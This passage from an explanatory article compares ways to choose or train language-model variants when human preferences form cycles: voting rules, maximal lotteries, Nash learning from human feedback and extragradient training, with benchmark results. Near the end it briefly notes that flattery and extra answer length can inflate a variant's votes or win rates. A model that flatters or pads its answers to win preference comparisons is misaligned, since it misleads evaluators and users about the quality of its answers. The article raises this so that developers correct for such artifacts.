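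An earlier, much larger gain shrank when the hybrid's developers repeated the comparison. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported 80.3% for a two-number General Preference Model built on Gemma-2B and 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. After retraining, the two models scored 81.0% and 79.8%, so most of the original gap came from a weaker Bradley–Terry baseline.

The hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model on artificial data with a cycle and a dominant answer, so it works as designed when a cycle is known to exist. For real votes, the best evidence is still indirect. Xing found slightly more misfit in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce, while Tang and colleagues found that flexible models predicted those votes no better than Elo. A more convincing test would be to collect many new votes on trios that the hybrid predicts to be cyclic and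 check whether the majority preferences form a cycle.

### Choosing one variant from the matrix

Suppose the developer has enough votes on every pair to trust the preference matrix. Several rules can then pick a winner.

- The Borda rule picks the variant with the highest average win probability.
- Copeland's rule picks the variant that beats the most others and ignores the size of each majority.
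- Ranked pairs accepts majorities one by one, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted majorities form a ranking.

None of these rules can choose among the three chatbots. Borda and Copeland both give the tie described earlier, and ranked pairs provides no basis for skipping one majority over another because they are all the same size. This results from the example rather than a defect in the rules, since the three variants have exactly the same pattern of wins and losses.

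When the majorities differ in size, some rules can pick a winner. In the earlier group with 45% accuracy voters, 30% warmth voters and 25% brevity voters, A beat B with 70%, B beat C with 75%, and C beat A with 55%. Ranked pairs accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C. Borda also picks A, while Copeland still gives a three-way tie.

The rules disagree more seriously when there is a Condorcet winner. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five voters. Call the variants J, K and L. Three voters rank them L, J, K, and two rank them J, K, L:

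| | against J | against K | against L | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| K | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| L | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

L beats both rivals, but Borda picks J because everybody prefers J to K. The Bradley–Terry model also puts J first. Copeland and ranked pairs pick L.

Choosing J by Borda count is defensible because nobody ranks J last, whereas two of the five voters rank L last. J may therefore be the better product for the group as a whole, but a developer who releases it should expect it to lose if L challenges it.

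Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each variant a rating, as Bradley–Terry does, but chooses the ratings to contradict as few votes as possible. If *N*(*x*, *y*) is the number of votes for *x* over *y*, the method minimizes

Σ *N*(*x*, *y*) × 1/(1 + *e*^((*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))/*τ*)),

summed over all ordered pairs. Each vote adds almost nothing if the ratings clearly agree with it and almost 1 if they clearly disagree. The constant *τ* sets how sharp the change is. Once J is well above K, raising J further gains almost nothing, so J's landslide over K can't lift it above L. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the penalty for contradicting a vote keeps growing with the gap in scores, which gives landslides more influence.

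With the five voters, the ranking L, J, K contradicts four of the 15 pairwise preferences, and J, L, K contradicts five. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best possible ratings always put a Condorcet winner first, but the calculation can get stuck before finding those ratings. On 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, the usual method put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 options, and in only 56% of cases with more.

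The method can't resolve the running example either. With 100 votes per pair, the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B each contradict 140 votes, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Choosing a mixture

A developer can also choose a variant at random, with probabilities set so that no variant would win more than half of the votes against the random choice, on average. This is called a maximal lottery. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two companies each choose a variant and compete for votes. If both use these probabilities, neither can expect to gain by departing from them. A maximal lottery always exists, even when every variant loses to another.

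For the running example, the lottery gives each chatbot a third. Any of the three wins 50% of votes against itself, 60% against one rival and 40% against the other, for an average of 50% against the mixture. Other mixtures do worse. If A had half of the probability and B and C a quarter each, C would win

0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 50% = 52.5%.

In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each variant a probability proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. If A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 55%, the excesses are 20, 25 and 5 points, so A gets 50%, B 10% and C 40%. C has the lowest Borda score but gets a large share because it is the only variant that beats A.

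| | Running example | Uneven cycle | Five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | tie | A | J |
| Copeland | tie | tie | L |
| Ranked pairs | tie | A | L |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | tie | A | L |
| Maximal lottery | a third each | 50% A, 10% B, 40% C | L |

The lottery also handles copies well. If an exact copy of A is added to the running example, A and the copy split A's one-third probability, and B and C keep one-third each. Under Bradley–Terry, adding the same copy made C the winner.

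One drawback is that a Condorcet winner gets all of the lottery's probability even if it beats each rival with only 51% of the votes.

### Training a model toward the mixture

A random choice among finished chatbots is less strange than it sounds, because a language model already chooses its answers at random. Its probabilities for the possible answers to a prompt are a lottery over those answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Rémi Munos and colleagues, 2023) uses this and makes the Nash equilibrium of a preference game the training goal. The trained model should win at least half of its comparisons against any other model.

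The method replaces the reward model with a preference model that predicts the winner of a pair and doesn't have to be transitive. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the equilibrium unique. The main training algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current model against a blend of itself and the original. Munos and colleagues proved that the final model reaches the equilibrium in a simplified case where each answer has its own adjustable probability. They also trained several models to summarize text.

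The blend is there because simple self-play can circle, as in the IPO loop described earlier.

With small enough steps, the average of all versions still approaches the equilibrium. But to use that average, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Researchers therefore look for methods whose latest version approaches the equilibrium too.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, do this by looking one step ahead. Each update has three steps:

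1. Make a trial update from the current model.
2. Collect preferences against the trial model's answers.
3. Return to the current model and make the real update using those preferences.

The trial shows where self-play is about to go, so the real update partly corrects for the turn. To see the effect, take the running example with the same starting point and step size as in the earlier table of training rounds, and leave out the pull toward the original model. After each number of updates, the three answers have these probabilities:

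| Updates | Simple self-play (A, B, C) | With a trial step (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 4 | 28%, 27%, 45% | 30%, 34%, 36% |
| 8 | 22%, 54%, 24% | 35%, 34%, 31% |
| 12 | 65%, 21%, 14% | 32%, 33%, 35% |

The model still cycles among the three options, but each cycle brings it closer to choosing each option a third of the time. The drawback is that every update requires two rounds of preferences.

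Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per update when preferences are exact and the pull toward the original model is included. Noisy preferences don't slow this convergence, but they leave some error at the end.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a related method that uses the previous round's preferences as its forecast and doesn't need a pull toward the original. On a three-way cycle, the method swings at first and then settles. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. The three chatbots meet this condition, but a realistic list of answers doesn't, because it includes bad answers that lose to all the good ones.

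### Gains on real language models

Zhou and colleagues used the new method to train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about safety. Their judge preferred the trained model to the original in 77% of comparisons, compared with 72–73% for simple self-play and about 73% for Nash-MD. In direct comparisons, the new method won 56–58% of the time against simple self-play and 53–56% against Nash-MD. The judge was another small Gemma model. The researchers treated its preferences as the true ones and also used it to pick the best versions from each training run.

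One reported example of non-transitivity is that a method called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the original model but beat Nash-MD directly. Both methods beat the original, so the majority preferences still rank MPO first, Nash-MD second and the original last, without a cycle. The result shows at most that a single score for each model doesn't fit the judge's preferences exactly.

A larger test comes from Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They argue that self-play can miss good answers that the model rarely writes, and they add a way to search for them. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they ran each method three times and averaged the results, with AI models as judges:

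| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, an earlier Nash method | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| New method, best setting | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

The Nash methods clearly did better here than the one that assumes Bradley–Terry. Handling cycles can't explain the gains, because the training preferences came from a reward model, which can't produce cycles. The gains must come from something else, such as the search for rare answers or differences in how the methods choose and use their samples.

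The hybrid model's results raise a similar doubt, because most of the useful signal seems to come from the scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used the hybrid model to train a Llama model over three rounds. With a preference model built on Gemma, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 44.8%, compared with 40.1% for training with a Bradley–Terry model. With a preference model built on Llama, the figures were 41.9% and 40.6%. The training schedule gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third, while the score part got extra weight throughout. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic part came first, lowered the win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%.

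Nash methods may well be good ways to train language models, but so far the size of their gains isn't evidence that cycles in human preferences matter much in practice.

### Deploying a mixture

A mixture of answers needs no special arrangements, because a single model produces them all. A mixture of finished chatbots is more awkward, because the developer has to maintain and safety-test every variant that could appear, and users may find that the chatbot's character changes between conversations. Permanently assigning each user one variant avoids these changes, but the developer still has to maintain and test every variant.

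The lottery does help with winner-stays selection. If the incumbent is the equal mixture of A, B and C, none of the three can beat it on average, so the cycle of replacements stops. A new variant can still replace the mixture if it beats it on average.

But when the cycle comes from different groups of users, random assignment ignores what each user prefers. If three equal groups care most about accuracy, warmth and brevity respectively, the lottery gives each user their favorite variant a third of the time and their least favorite just as often. Letting users choose would give everyone their favorite. A lottery makes more sense if the developer can't offer a choice or if each person's own preferences are cyclic.

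### Artifacts and the cost of votes

All of these rules use the preference matrix, so whatever influenced the votes also affects their results. If flattery gives one variant 51% of the votes against every rival, that variant is the Condorcet winner. Copeland, ranked pairs, Soft Condorcet Optimization and the maximal lottery would all choose it, given accurate win probabilities. Developers have to correct for artifacts such as flattery before applying any of these rules.

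A more flexible preference model can be more prone to picking up artifacts such as answer length. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models with the General Preference Model and with Bradley–Terry. The models trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates in all 12 settings, but did worse in ten of them after a correction for length. In one setting their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. The judge was an AI model, so people might not have rewarded the extra length.

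The rules also need votes on many pairs. A full round-robin needs as many votes as making every challenger face all earlier winners, which took over 13 times as many votes in a year as winner-stays selection. Even 101 votes per pair may be too few when the two variants are close. In the uneven cycle, 55% of voters prefer C to A, but a 101-vote sample would have A winning about 16% of the time. The measured cycle would then disappear, and the lottery would give A 100% instead of 50%.

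Some methods rank players more accurately than others when many pairs have never met. Lanctot and colleagues simulated contests among 20 players and checked how well each method recovered the players' true ranking. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest, while Borda and maximal lotteries did badly. On 31,049 games of Diplomacy, Soft Condorcet Optimization also predicted new results slightly better than Elo or Copeland. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries were too slow to run with 52,958 players, but they would be fast enough for a few dozen chatbots.

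The simulated players had fixed skills, so their true order contained no cycle. But when preferences may be cyclic, no rule can reliably infer the result for a pair that was never compared, as the Bradley–Terry fit without votes between A and C showed. Developers can save votes by leaving out clearly weak variants and comparing every pair among the few strongest, since a cycle among losing variants doesn't affect the choice of a Condorcet winner.
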